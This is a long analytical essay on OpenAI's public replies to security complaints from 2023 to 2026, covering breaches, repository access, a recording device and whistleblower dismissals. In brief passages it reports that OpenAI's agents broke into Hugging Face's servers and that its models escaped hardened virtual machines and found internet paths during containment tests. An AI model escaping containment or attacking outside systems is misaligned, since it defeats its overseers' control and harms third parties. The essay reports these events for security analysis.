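Companies focus on customer data in their replies partly because the law has accustomed them to doing so. Every US state has a breach-notification law, which generally applies when an unauthorised person obtains personal information about the state's residents. California's law, which is typical, requires a business to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has acquired. The law's definition of personal information includes a name with a Social Security number, or an email address with its password.

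The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data much more broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person. A company that discovers a breach of such data must notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. But a note explaining how to train a language model more cheaply doesn't relate to an identifiable person, so stealing it triggers neither the GDPR nor the state laws.

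Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, companies listed on a US stock exchange must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft of algorithmic secrets could therefore be material even if no customer lost anything. The rule could not have applied to OpenAI's breach, because OpenAI had no listed shares and the reporting duty only took effect in December 2023. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state.

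When a company discovers an intrusion, its lawyers need to know quickly whether it involved anyone's personal data, because a deadline may already be running. "No customer information was taken" nearly answers their question, and because somebody has already checked it, it is natural to reuse when a reporter calls.

Saying that no customer or partner data was taken doesn't fully settle the legal question, because state laws also protect employees' personal data. A staff forum is full of employees' names and messages. If those messages included the kinds of details the laws cover, OpenAI could have owed its employees a notice even if no customer was affected. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that this happened, and OpenAI informed employees at the April meeting anyway.

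### What the staff were worried about

Jackson reports that some employees took the breach as a sign that state-sponsored hackers could later exploit the company's weaknesses. A government that wants to build its own advanced AI gains little from a list of ChatGPT subscribers. It would much rather have OpenAI researchers' discussions of what worked, which is the kind of material the intruder reportedly took.

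Aschenbrenner made the argument in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. He granted that the theft of the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would matter little. He was concerned about the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and companies had a few years to prepare to protect those. But they were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind AGI, and he thought they were "barely able to defend" against amateurs using other people's tools, let alone against China's Ministry of State Security. On this view, the 2023 intruder took some of the information that most urgently needed protection.

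Aschenbrenner may have overrated the danger. A forum post can be wrong or soon out of date, and a rival still needs the chips and engineers to use it. But OpenAI treated this sort of information as valuable at the time. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, withheld the model's architecture, size and training method, citing both competition and safety. The company can hardly have thought such details too trivial to worry about in April.

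The claim about the lone intruder is relevant to the staff's fear but not reassuring. Employees were asking whether a foreign intelligence service *could* get in. If one person with no government behind them managed it, a service with hundreds of trained staff and years to spend would seem to have had a good chance. OpenAI can answer that it has since fixed the fault, and that a single lucky find is weak evidence about the rest of its defences. That is a fair point, but only OpenAI has the details of the fault and the repair needed to judge it. Its promise to "continue to invest" in security is too general to answer the staff's fear.

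### Whether there was a second incident

A month before the breach became public, Aschenbrenner described a security incident at OpenAI in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote the internal memo calling the company's security inadequate and showed it to a few colleagues and some company leaders. A few weeks later, he said, a "major security incident" prompted him to share it with board members. He didn't say what the incident was.

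After The New York Times reported the forum breach, other outlets linked it to Aschenbrenner's memo to the board. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led him to send the memo. The Times, in the passage that SecurityWeek quotes, said only that he sent it "after the breach", which doesn't establish that the breach prompted him. OpenAI responded as though he had been talking about the forum breach. It told the Times that it disagreed with his "characterizations of our security", and that it had dealt with the incident before he joined the company.

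The dates support OpenAI's account on the last point. Aschenbrenner told Patel, in an interview published on 4 June 2024, that a lawyer had questioned him "a bit over a month ago", shortly before his dismissal. Fortune (2025) puts the dismissal two months before his essays came out, which also indicates a date around April 2024. He said he was "right before my cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, normally a year after starting work, so he probably started in the spring or early summer of 2023. This fits with Patel's remark that Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, when it had only just begun. OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. Executives had told the staff about the forum breach in April 2023.

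But if OpenAI is right about this, the forum breach is a poor match for the incident Aschenbrenner described. He could not have circulated an internal memo before he worked there, and he placed the incident a few weeks after the memo. That would put the incident in mid-2023 at the earliest, when the forum breach was at least several weeks old and probably several months old.

The two accounts can describe the same event only if someone has the order wrong. Aschenbrenner, who was recalling events of the previous year, might have missed the April meeting, learnt about the forum breach after writing his memo, and later remembered the breach as happening after the memo. But he also said that the board apparently "hassled leadership about security" after he shared the memo. The board had known about the forum breach since the spring, so the breach would be a slightly odd reason for a new complaint,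 though the memo alone might have prompted one.

Patel's transcript once linked its mention of the incident to an item that, according to a footnote now in the transcript, was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item, so it neither confirms nor rules out that he meant the forum breach.

Wodecki mentions one publicly known attack from about the right period, in which a group with ties to Russia knocked ChatGPT offline in November 2023. No source connects it to Aschenbrenner's memo, and a link seems unlikely because the memo was about theft and this kind of attack doesn't steal anything.

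The dates suggest that there were two incidents, but the only evidence for the later one is Aschenbrenner's word, and he was in open dispute with the company when he gave it. OpenAI replied in July 2024 that it had handled one incident before he arrived, so it is still unclear whether another happened afterwards. The company could have settled this by stating whether it had any major security incident between May and December 2023, and a simple yes or no would have given attackers almost no useful information.

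### The case for keeping quiet, and the reply to it

A defender of OpenAI's silence could argue that breach notices exist to let people protect themselves. People can change a leaked password, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done anything comparable about a stolen description of a model. An announcement would also have alerted other hackers that OpenAI's staff discussed valuable secrets in a place an outsider had already reached, and alerted potential buyers that someone had a copy. OpenAI did inform its board, which could demand better controls, and its employees, who could be more careful about what they posted. Executives who wanted to cover up the breach would hardly have told the whole company. If the executives had closed the way in, and were right that the intruder had no government backing, publicity would have done some harm and little good.

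This is a respectable argument, and most companies that lose trade secrets probably reason the same way. But it is mainly an argument against publicity, and the FBI can investigate confidentially. It can also get records from internet providers and compare an intrusion with others it knows about, which OpenAI could not do itself. The executives reportedly decided against calling the FBI because they believed the intruder had no foreign connections, but the FBI was better placed than anyone at OpenAI to find out whether that was so. A report would have taken up lawyers' time and reduced the company's control over what happened next. Those drawbacks seem modest if there was even a small chance that the designs were going to a foreign government.

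The argument against publicity also gets weaker with time. Once OpenAI had repaired the fault, it could have published a short notice that left out how the intruder got in. The notice would have been useful to business customers deciding whether to send OpenAI confidential documents and to officials considering how to regulate AI, even though none of them had lost any data. Potential buyers of the stolen material would also have learnt that it existed, but the intruder could have told them that from the start. A delay of some weeks or months is therefore easy to defend, but fifteen months is much harder, particularly as the breach became public only because two people talked to a newspaper.

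OpenAI was more open about its next well-known security case. In October 2026 the company and the FBI both spoke publicly about the hidden recorder, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Customer data was not at issue there either. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the executives of 2023, because the later case involved a suspect with foreign contacts, and his arrest would have made it public anyway. Still, the company's stated view of what is at stake has changed. In 2023 its executives reportedly judged the danger to national security by who the intruder was. In November 2026 Widmann reportedly described protecting the technology as a national matter, whoever might be trying to take it.

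## Replies limited to certain systems and to the present: OpenAI in November 2026

In 2024 OpenAI answered questions about the theft of its design details by naming things the intruder had not accessed. Two years later it faced a wider complaint about its security practices since before ChatGPT existed. It gave more detail in response, but mostly about particular systems as they stood in November 2026.

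### What the five people said

The complaint came from five people familiar with the company. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), first published on 3 November, reports that some staff were raising concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. It also reports that some who went to top leaders or the board concluded that keeping up with Google and Anthropic took priority over security.

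Some of the claims have more support than others. All five described the monorepo and the wide circulation of research notes. Three described the gaps in security reviews, and two said that OpenAI had recently begun to change its approach. Only one gave the share of engineers whom OpenAI moved to security work in August, the story's most striking number. Five people who agree are better evidence than one, but former colleagues may have discussed their accounts with each other, and people who left at different times may be describing different years.

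Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made the claim about speed under his own name. He wrote on X, as quoted by AsiaOne, that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is a judgement about the priorities of the industry's leaders in general rather than an account of a particular decision. But it fits the emails that The New York Times saw, in which OpenAI executives told two worried employees that testing had to go ahead quickly.

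OpenAI had reasons to keep access wide. Extra controls take up engineers' time and slow research, and an engineer who can search the whole company's code can reuse a colleague's solution without asking permission. According to EconoTimes, Reuters also reported that comparatively open research practices help the AI companies recruit staff and encourage creative work. OpenAI could have defended its old arrangements by arguing that these benefits were worth the risk, but in the replies that Reuters reported, it described its protections instead.

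| Allegation | OpenAI's reply | What the reply concedes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody who could open the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work | Much of the most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls; the monorepo lacks some of the code, and lacks the weights | OpenAI has a monorepo, and probably keeps some of its most sensitive work outside the separate repositories | Who can read the monorepo, what sensitive material it holds, and when the separate repositories began |
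| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a motivated outsider might find it | The company has restricted access to sensitive work | Access used to be wider, if Reuters paraphrased closely | When the restriction came, which notes it covers, and who read them before |
| Internal tools for testing models did not get regular security reviews | They get regular reviews now | A hint that reviews used to be irregular or absent | When the reviews began, how often they happen, and whether they cover every change |
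| Outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information with relative ease | OpenAI is a prime target and invests heavily in defence | That the threat is real | How hard a break-in would be, and whether anyone has managed one |
| Leaders heard the warnings and did not act on them | Recent actions show the security programme finding risks and responding | Nothing about earlier years | What the leaders and the board did with the warnings |

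### What sits in the monorepo

The staff's complaint about the code is technically plausible because of how GitHub, which hosts OpenAI's monorepo, handles permissions. Plumb explains that a company can give an account access to some repositories and not others, but cannot use those permissions to block access to one directory inside a repository. Other controls can stop an account from changing code without a colleague's approval, but they don't limit what it can read. So if OpenAI kept a sensitive project in the monorepo, everyone who could read the monorepo could presumably read that project too.

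OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories, which is the usual remedy. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code which needs different levels of protection may not belong in the same monorepo. If OpenAI has moved its most valuable projects out, the staff could be right about the monorepo, but the danger could be much smaller than readers of the Reuters story would suppose. OpenAI deserves credit for addressing the complaint directly.

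The words "much of" make the reply less reassuring. OpenAI had every reason to write "all" if that was true, so a reader may infer that it wasn't, or at least that nobody there was willing to vouch for every file. The remaining work isn't necessarily in the monorepo. Some of it may be in documents, datasets or internal messages with their own controls. "Much" is also vague, and need not mean more than half.

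OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo does not contain all of its code. The five people had said that it contained *most* of the code, so OpenAI denied a larger claim than the one its staff had made. Both statements can be true. A single project kept elsewhere would make OpenAI's denial true, and the monorepo could still contain most of the code.

OpenAI also said, without qualification, that the monorepo does not hold the model weights. This matters because it means that someone who copied the whole monorepo could not simply run OpenAI's models. But the staff had not told Reuters that the weights were there, and engineers would not normally keep such enormous files alongside ordinary code. A thief who wanted algorithmic secrets would look for the code that trains the models, which the statement about weights does not cover.

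According to AsiaOne, OpenAI denied that the monorepo holds "all of its code or critical details" of its models. If "all of" applies only to the code, OpenAI was saying that the monorepo holds no critical details, which would be a strong denial. If it also applies to the critical details, OpenAI was saying only that some of them are elsewhere. The wording is Reuters' paraphrase, so we can't tell from it which OpenAI meant.

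The difference matters because other unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that the same repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", as *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* reports (Deutscher, 2026). The weaker reading of OpenAI's sentence does not conflict with their account. On the stronger reading, either those sources were wrong, or OpenAI removed the secrets before November, or it does not count its training methods as critical details of its models. A written answer on whether the monorepo contains unpublished training methods would clear this up.

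OpenAI also spoke in the present tense, so a repository created in October 2026 would fit the description it gave in November. Its staff were complaining about a period that began before the end of 2022. There is a little evidence that OpenAI had separate repositories before October 2026. In May 2026 attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI said the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material, such as passwords and keys, from certain "code repositories", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). The plural suggests that OpenAI's code was in more than one repository by then, but it does not show whether the most sensitive work was in any of those repositories.

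### Research notes on GitHub and Slack

The five people described the problem with research notes as partly in the past, though some employees worried that motivated outsiders could still find crucial information in them. OpenAI and one of the five both said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. This is among the better-supported claims in the exchange, because a critic has little reason to invent a fact that helps the company.

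OpenAI's statement that it "has restricted" access to sensitive work is also the nearest it came to an express admission, because it implies that access was wider before. EconoTimes, however, writes that access "was restricted", which could describe a longstanding arrangement. AsiaOne's version is probably closer to the original, since AsiaOne reprinted the Reuters story and EconoTimes summarised it.

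Even on AsiaOne's wording, OpenAI admitted only a change. US courts would not treat the tightening as proof that the old arrangement was negligent, for the same reasons they do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence. OpenAI was smaller and had fewer secrets in 2022, so letting researchers read one another's notes may have been sensible. A reader can fairly conclude that more people could once read sensitive notes than OpenAI now thinks wise.

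Anyone who copied notes before the restriction still has them, including employees who have since joined competitors. OpenAI also decides which work counts as sensitive, and notes that look harmless individually can reveal a research direction when read together. An AI agent can now piece them together in an afternoon, which used to take people much longer.

AI agents have weakened an old protection for code in the same way. The monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have put off some would-be thieves, the sources told Reuters, but agents can now search that much material. This helps to explain why a complaint from 2022 could seem exaggerated at the time and urgent four years later, even if nobody at OpenAI had loosened any controls.

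### Reviews of internal tools

Accounts of the Reuters story differ over what OpenAI staff alleged about internal tools. According to EconoTimes, staff said that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of the internal environments in which it tests models. According to Radar Digital, three people said that researchers' changes to testing tools did not always go through regular reviews. The second allegation is more specific. A company that inspects a tool every six months can still miss a dangerous change that a researcher makes the day after an inspection.

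OpenAI replied that its internal tools are now reviewed regularly. This answers the EconoTimes version of the allegation well, but the Radar Digital version poorly. The reply leaves out how often the reviews happen, who does them, and whether a researcher can change a tool between reviews without anyone checking.

When staff complain that reviews were not regular, and the company replies that they are regular now, most listeners would take the company to be accepting the complaint. That inference is reasonable but weak, because OpenAI could add "as they always have been" without contradicting itself, and the word "now" may be the reporter's.

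OpenAI's own documents are more useful for dating the change. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote a technical report on the incident that ends with a plan for its research infrastructure. The plan includes network and access protections across all research, tighter confinement of running programs, better monitoring, and "regular automated security testing". This suggests that OpenAI considered its existing testing inadequate in the summer of 2026, and that the reviews it described to Reuters may have been only a few months old. It doesn't prove that regular testing was absent before, because a company may list work it has already begun in a plan.

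In October OpenAI went further with *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post about the places where it trains and tests unreleased models. The company says it strengthened containment, partly by building environments with no connection to the internet, and then had its strongest models try to break out. It says the models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and new paths to the internet. The disclosure is candid, and it also indicates that a serious search still found important weaknesses in these environments in the autumn of 2026, years after staff say they first complained about OpenAI's security. But these models were far better than anything available in 2022, so an earlier review by people might have missed the same faults.

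### Whether the leaders acted

The staff's broadest allegation is that leaders knew about the weaknesses and left them unfixed. In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, pointed to "the actions we've taken recently" without saying which ones. These could include the new sprint, moving engineers, or the discovery of the recording device, but anything recent falls outside the years the staff were mainly talking about.

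OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up the work after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The changes included stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. In March 2025 OpenAI also raised its maximum reward to outsiders for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, as eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reported. Management therefore did act on security, but this doesn't contradict Reuters' sources, who said some staff had concluded that security came second to competition. A company can spend more on security and still rank it second.

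These measures also make OpenAI's defence in November look oddly incomplete. The company could have answered the charge of inaction directly by telling Reuters what it changed after each round of warnings, with rough dates. Old dates would be of little use to an attacker. Perhaps the spokesperson did supply dates and Reuters cut them, or perhaps nobody at OpenAI had tracked which warnings led to which changes.

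A summary printed with The New York Times' September story in The Straits Times says that OpenAI at first dismissed several flaws that independent researchers had reported. Companies that pay for bug reports receive many worthless ones and will inevitably dismiss some valid ones. But a pattern of dismissing outsiders' reports would make the staff's account of how their own reports were received somewhat easier to believe.

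### What Hacktron reached

The best outside check on this came from Hacktron, the startup whose researchers got into the monorepo. Reporters learnt of the break-in in September 2026, but it happened earlier in the summer. Plumb dates the takeover of OpenAI's forum to 25 July, whereas Deutscher says the files were accessible until 24 June, when the researchers reported the problem. One of them presumably has the month wrong. Either way, the researchers got in before OpenAI moved engineers to security work in August and well before it replied to Reuters in November.

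The researchers stopped after proposing one harmless change and did not read the source code, so they cannot confirm that the monorepo held algorithmic secrets. That claim still rests on The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The researchers also did not test whether they could get from the monorepo into the separate repositories that OpenAI later described to Reuters.

The result supports the staff on two points. One employee's account was enough to open the monorepo, so OpenAI had not limited access to a few closely guarded users. Outsiders also got in, within three days of finding the first flaw. Whether they did so with "relative ease" depends on which attackers they are compared with. The researchers were skilled and used Anthropic's latest models, but there were only three of them, and a foreign intelligence service could assemble a far larger team.

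It gives less support to the staff's claim that *anybody* with access to code could see sensitive projects. Neither Plumb nor Deutscher says what job the employee whose account was hijacked did. An engineer who works across many projects might need broad access, and another employee's account might have exposed much less.

Hacktron's work also gives reason to doubt that storing research notes in several places protected them, since one employee's account could lead to all of them. Employees can connect other services to their ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and the researchers wrote that they "could theoretically access" a huge range of material, including Slack and email, though they did not try. An intruder's access would have depended on which services each employee had connected and what that employee was allowed to read.

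None of this contradicts what OpenAI told Reuters. The company claimed strict access controls for its separate repositories but not for the monorepo, which Hacktron reached. A reader who remembers the reply as "OpenAI says its code has strict access controls" would wrongly think that Hacktron had disproved it.

To OpenAI's credit, it fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the researchers reported it. The forum's supplier shares some of the blame, because one of the two flaws was in image software that the supplier had failed to update, although a fix had existed for about a year. The other flaw was in how OpenAI had set up its own sign-in system. Deutscher reports that this system managed employees' access to both the public forum and sensitive internal systems. Because anyone on the internet can reach a customer forum, a cautious designer would keep it separate from the company's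 code.

The TanStack attack in May is weaker evidence about the staff's complaints, but it involved real criminals. OpenAI said the attackers took only credentials and no other information or code was affected. It also found "no evidence" that they had compromised its intellectual property. Stolen credentials are valuable mainly for the access they give later, so the reassurance depends on how quickly OpenAI cancelled them.

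### The recording device

Reuters' story opens with a case that involved no hacking. Somebody hid a recorder in toilet paper in the executives' conference room, and Radar Digital reports that it was found on 30 September 2026. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the 35-year-old engineer whom prosecutors accuse of installing it.

These are accusations. Prosecutors included a still from surveillance video in a charging document, and AsiaOne reproduces the image and dates it to 5 October. It shows a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, looking behind the television where the device had been. If both dates are right, he was there five days after somebody found the recorder. He might have come back for it, or there might be another explanation that a jury would accept. Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

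The court filing describes searches about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. It also says that Alfozan used the company's internal AI tool to find out which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Prosecutors could use a log to show that somebody typed a question into the tool, but they would need other evidence to show why.

If the filing is accurate, it gives an example of what the staff had complained about, since an engineer could find documents with no obvious bearing on his work. The example is imperfect because travel plans are different from code, and OpenAI may have meant many employees to see them so that they could prepare for meetings. The AI tool may also have shown him only documents he could already open, making the search quicker without widening his access. The filing, as Reuters describes it, is about finding documents and does not settle whether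 he had permission to read them.

Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised that the device was found. Their reaction is evidence that they had little confidence in OpenAI's security, but it is easy to claim not to be surprised in hindsight. Radar Digital rightly notes that nobody has shown that the practices the staff criticised caused the incident. Even perfect controls on the monorepo would not stop an employee with a badge from hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

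OpenAI can point out that somebody found the recorder and that an arrest followed within two weeks. How long the recorder had been there and what it captured would be better evidence of the quality of the defence than the arrest is.

### The repairs

Reuters reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One person said that Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's *production* engineers to security work in August. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that 25% of its *product* engineers took part in its previous security sprint, a short period in which a company drops other work to find and fix weaknesses.

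The two job titles are easy to confuse. Product engineers build the features that customers use, while production engineers usually keep the live systems running. Radar Digital also writes "production", but it relied on Reuters, so it isn't independent support. "Product" is more likely to be right, because the figure comes from the company and Sottiaux runs product development. If both figures describe the same event, the person who spoke to Reuters also made it sound more lasting than it was, because "reassigned" suggests a new job and people normally return to their old one after a sprint. The figures could still describe separate events, as EconoTimes gives no date for the sprint.

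OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a page about its system for using AI to find and repair flaws, describes a recent sprint in more detail. It says that more than 250 people took part and treated the work as urgently as a response to an incident. A chart shows how many of the most serious findings staff marked as completed or resolved each week. A note under the chart cautions that a recorded completion does not prove that anyone deployed the fix and independently verified it. The chart is therefore better evidence of how much work staff did than of how much safer OpenAI's systems became.

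On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint. Researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, will work with OpenAI's own teams, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences and look for weaknesses. In the announcement, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", though he is not a neutral judge because his firm is a partner in the project. OpenAI had not given a start date when Reuters reported the plan the next day.

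The company also changed what it pays outsiders who report flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives the details:

| Kind of reward | New terms |
|---|---|
| Medium, high and critical findings | Midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average |
| Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Base reward of up to $30,000 |
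| Exceptional critical findings | Base reward of up to $100,000, as before |
| Exceptional findings with all bonuses | Up to $172,000 in total |

The headline figure makes the rise in the top reward look larger than it is. The highest base reward has stayed at $100,000 since March 2025, and the increase comes from bonuses for good reports and for loyal contributors. The larger rewards for ordinary findings may do more good, because researchers make such findings far more often. OpenAI also agreed to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, which a company interested only in publicity could easily have skipped.

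Sprints and bounties are good ways to find flaws that let outsiders in. The staff were also complaining about how much an insider could read with valid permissions, which a bug hunter would not normally report as a flaw. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closer to addressing their complaint in an August post, *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that the company uses AI to look for "overly privileged identities", meaning accounts that can do more than their owners need, and that it embraces least privilege, the principle of giving each account only the access it needs. He did not say how many such accounts the company had found or whether it had cut anyone's access to the monorepo.

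### A working programme or a late answer

OpenAI's defenders can make a coherent case from these facts that the company began to tighten its security in 2024, sped up in 2025 and made a much larger effort in 2026 as AI-assisted attacks became more dangerous. OpenAI repaired a flaw in under a day after Hacktron reported it, and the recording device led to an arrest. In its October post, OpenAI wrote of "resuming" frontier training with stronger defences, which implies that some training had stopped. Defenders can argue that a company that always put speed first would not have stopped it, and that employees who left before August could have seen few of these changes.

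On this account, the early warnings may have been premature. Dividing up the monorepo in 2022 would have slowed a small company's research to protect secrets that were worth less then, from attackers who would have struggled to understand the code. A manager could have understood the warning and reasonably postponed acting on it.

The less flattering account relies on the same chronology. Staff raised concerns before the end of 2022, yet in the summer of 2026 one hijacked account still gave access to the monorepo. The largest known repair effort came in August, after Hacktron's break-in and attacks by OpenAI's own agents on another company. Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated" the models' abilities in real cyberattacks, and that the resulting safety requirements added urgency to the company's security work. He was describing a response to an incident, but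 the risk of wide access was already known. As Avakian told Plumb, least-privilege access has been around for years.

The late-answer account fits the monorepo better. By 2025, OpenAI was one of the world's most valuable private companies, which OODA Loop valued at $300 billion, and it was already worried about Chinese rivals. The argument that its secrets were not yet worth the trouble therefore no longer held, more than a year before Hacktron got in. The kinder account fits OpenAI's quick handling of specific incidents. Both accounts can be true, since a few engineers can repair a reported flaw in a day, while dividing up a monorepo disrupts everybody's work for months and produces nothing to sell.

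Neither account shows that leaders ignored what they heard. They may have considered the warnings carefully and decided badly, or made changes that the five people never learnt about. The minutes of the board meetings where staff's concerns came up would be better evidence than anything OpenAI or its critics have said, as would the date when the company moved its most sensitive projects into separate repositories. If the move happened in 2023, the staff's warnings probably had some effect, but if it happened in September 2026, OpenAI had only just separated the projects when it told Reuters about the separation.

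## Replies about why the employee was dismissed

If the person who gave a warning has since lost their job, the company can answer by talking about the dismissal, as OpenAI did in 2024 and again in October 2026, and Meta did in 2025. The company gives a reason for the dismissal, such as poor performance or mishandled documents, and often denies that it was related to the warning. If the denial is true, the company did not punish the employee for speaking up, but it may still have had the weakness the employee described.

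Whether an employee's security warning was correct and whether the company was justified in dismissing the employee are separate questions. Suppose an engineer discovers that anyone on the staff can copy the model weights, and proves it by taking a copy home. The engineer is right about the weakness, but the company has an excellent reason for the dismissal. Suppose instead that an engineer reports a weakness that a different team fixed last year, and a manager who dislikes complaints fires the engineer for reporting it. The dismissal is retaliation even though the warning was mistaken.

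Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law Attaullah Baig used against Meta, protects employees who reasonably believed that their employer was breaking certain rules, even if they were wrong. It may not protect an employee who was right about a vulnerability, so a court's decision about the dismissal may reveal very little about the employer's security.

The reason for a dismissal can still be weak evidence about whether the employee's security warning was accurate. If a company shows that a former employee lied during an investigation, readers have less reason to believe claims that rest on that person's word. Poor performance gives them less reason for doubt, since someone who misses deadlines can still count how many colleagues have access to a database. Proof of retaliation adds little support for the warning, because managers may punish an accurate warning that embarrasses them but also resent false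 alarms.

When a company explains why it dismissed an employee, it often concedes something about what the employee knew. If it accuses them of leaking sensitive information, it accepts that they had that information, so it cannot easily claim later that they were too junior to know how the company worked.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he later said he had considered "egregiously insufficient". After a security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this and that human resources (HR) gave him an official warning. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said that HR had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

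OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner some months later. He said the immediate reason was that he had shared a document about preparedness, safety and security with outside researchers. He also said that he had removed the sensitive material first and that colleagues shared documents in this way all the time. According to Transformer, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner considered that information already public, because OpenAI had published its aim of solving misalignment within four years.

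The employee said OpenAI had also given him other reasons. OpenAI found him "unforthcoming" because he could not remember who had received the document, and it objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. But he said the people who dismissed him told him explicitly that the security memo was a major reason, and that it was why "this is a firing and not a warning".

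OpenAI did not comment to Transformer in June 2024. A month later, it told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation". It also disagreed with "many of" his claims, including those about its security.

| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's public reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He raised concerns while he worked there | Yes | Takes this for granted | Agreed |
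| The memo was a major reason for his dismissal | Yes, and OpenAI told him so | The concerns "did not lead to" it | In conflict |
| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate | Yes | Disagrees with how he described it | In conflict, without details from OpenAI |
| HR warned him for sending the memo to the board | Yes | No answer | Unanswered |
| The document he shared held nothing sensitive | Yes | No answer, though he says OpenAI told him otherwise in private | Unanswered |

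OpenAI's statement and Aschenbrenner's account of the memo may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's statement was about his concerns, whereas he says HR warned him for sending them to the board. A company could sincerely say that it welcomed the concerns and objected only to his going over his managers' heads. "Lead to" is also ambiguous. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the shared document set off the process and the memo made the penalty heavier. OpenAI might then say that the document led to his dismissal, even though he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo.

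Most readers would understand OpenAI's denial to mean that the memo made no difference to his dismissal. On that reading, either OpenAI or Aschenbrenner is wrong.

OpenAI's use of "many of" rather than "all" suggests that it accepted some of Aschenbrenner's claims, or at least did not want to dispute them. But the wording gives little indication of which ones. By July 2024 he had given the interview and published a long series of essays, and OpenAI may have been including his claims about AI progress or government policy. A reader therefore cannot infer that the company accepted his account of what happened with HR.

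That story comes from one man in dispute with his former employer, as thezvi pointed out while finding it persuasive. Still, he gave details that OpenAI could easily have contradicted and some that reflect badly on him, such as his failure to remember who had received the document. An official HR warning should exist in writing. If the warning lists his memo to the board as the reason, that would confirm an important part of his account, but not that the memo affected the later decision to dismiss him.

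Nothing OpenAI said about his dismissal establishes whether he was right about security. The forum breach of early 2023 shows that one intruder could reach valuable research discussions, and Hacktron's work in 2026 shows that a single hijacked account could open the monorepo. Both fit his general complaint, but they don't establish how well OpenAI protected its model weights when he wrote the memo.

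### Baig's lawsuit against Meta

Baig's case concerns WhatsApp and its users' data. Meta also builds AI, but Baig did not allege that it guards model weights badly. His case is useful here because a court has considered his dismissal, while none has considered Aschenbrenner's.

Baig says he found "systemic cybersecurity failures" in 2021, soon after joining WhatsApp. According to Bloomberg Law, he alleged that 1,500 engineers had "unrestricted access to user data", a claim that closely resembles the complaints about OpenAI's code. He also alleged that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. By 2024, according to the complaint as cited in *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (Schneier, 2025), takeovers were locking as many as 400,000 users out of their accounts every day. Baig argued that Meta was violating its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),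 under which it had paid a $5 billion penalty.

The allegations against Meta are unusually specific. Meta could answer the first by saying how many engineers had access, what they could see and whether anyone had to approve their access. Carl Woog of WhatsApp instead attributed the allegations, in an email that Bloomberg Law quoted, to a man who he said had been dismissed for poor performance and had gone public with "distorted claims".

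Woog went further than OpenAI had in its remark about Aschenbrenner's separation, because he criticised the claims themselves by calling them "distorted". But it is hard to know how much he was denying. A distorted claim normally starts from something real, so he may have meant that engineers had wide access for good reasons, that there were fewer than 1,500 of them, or that the account takeovers had little to do with Meta's own defences.

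Baig's side made the opposite mistake of treating his dismissal as proof that his warning was correct. His lawyer Jennifer Gibson, of the whistleblower group Psst.org, said that Meta could "fix the problems or attack the messenger" and had chosen the second. But a company can do both, and it can also attack an employee whose warning is wrong.

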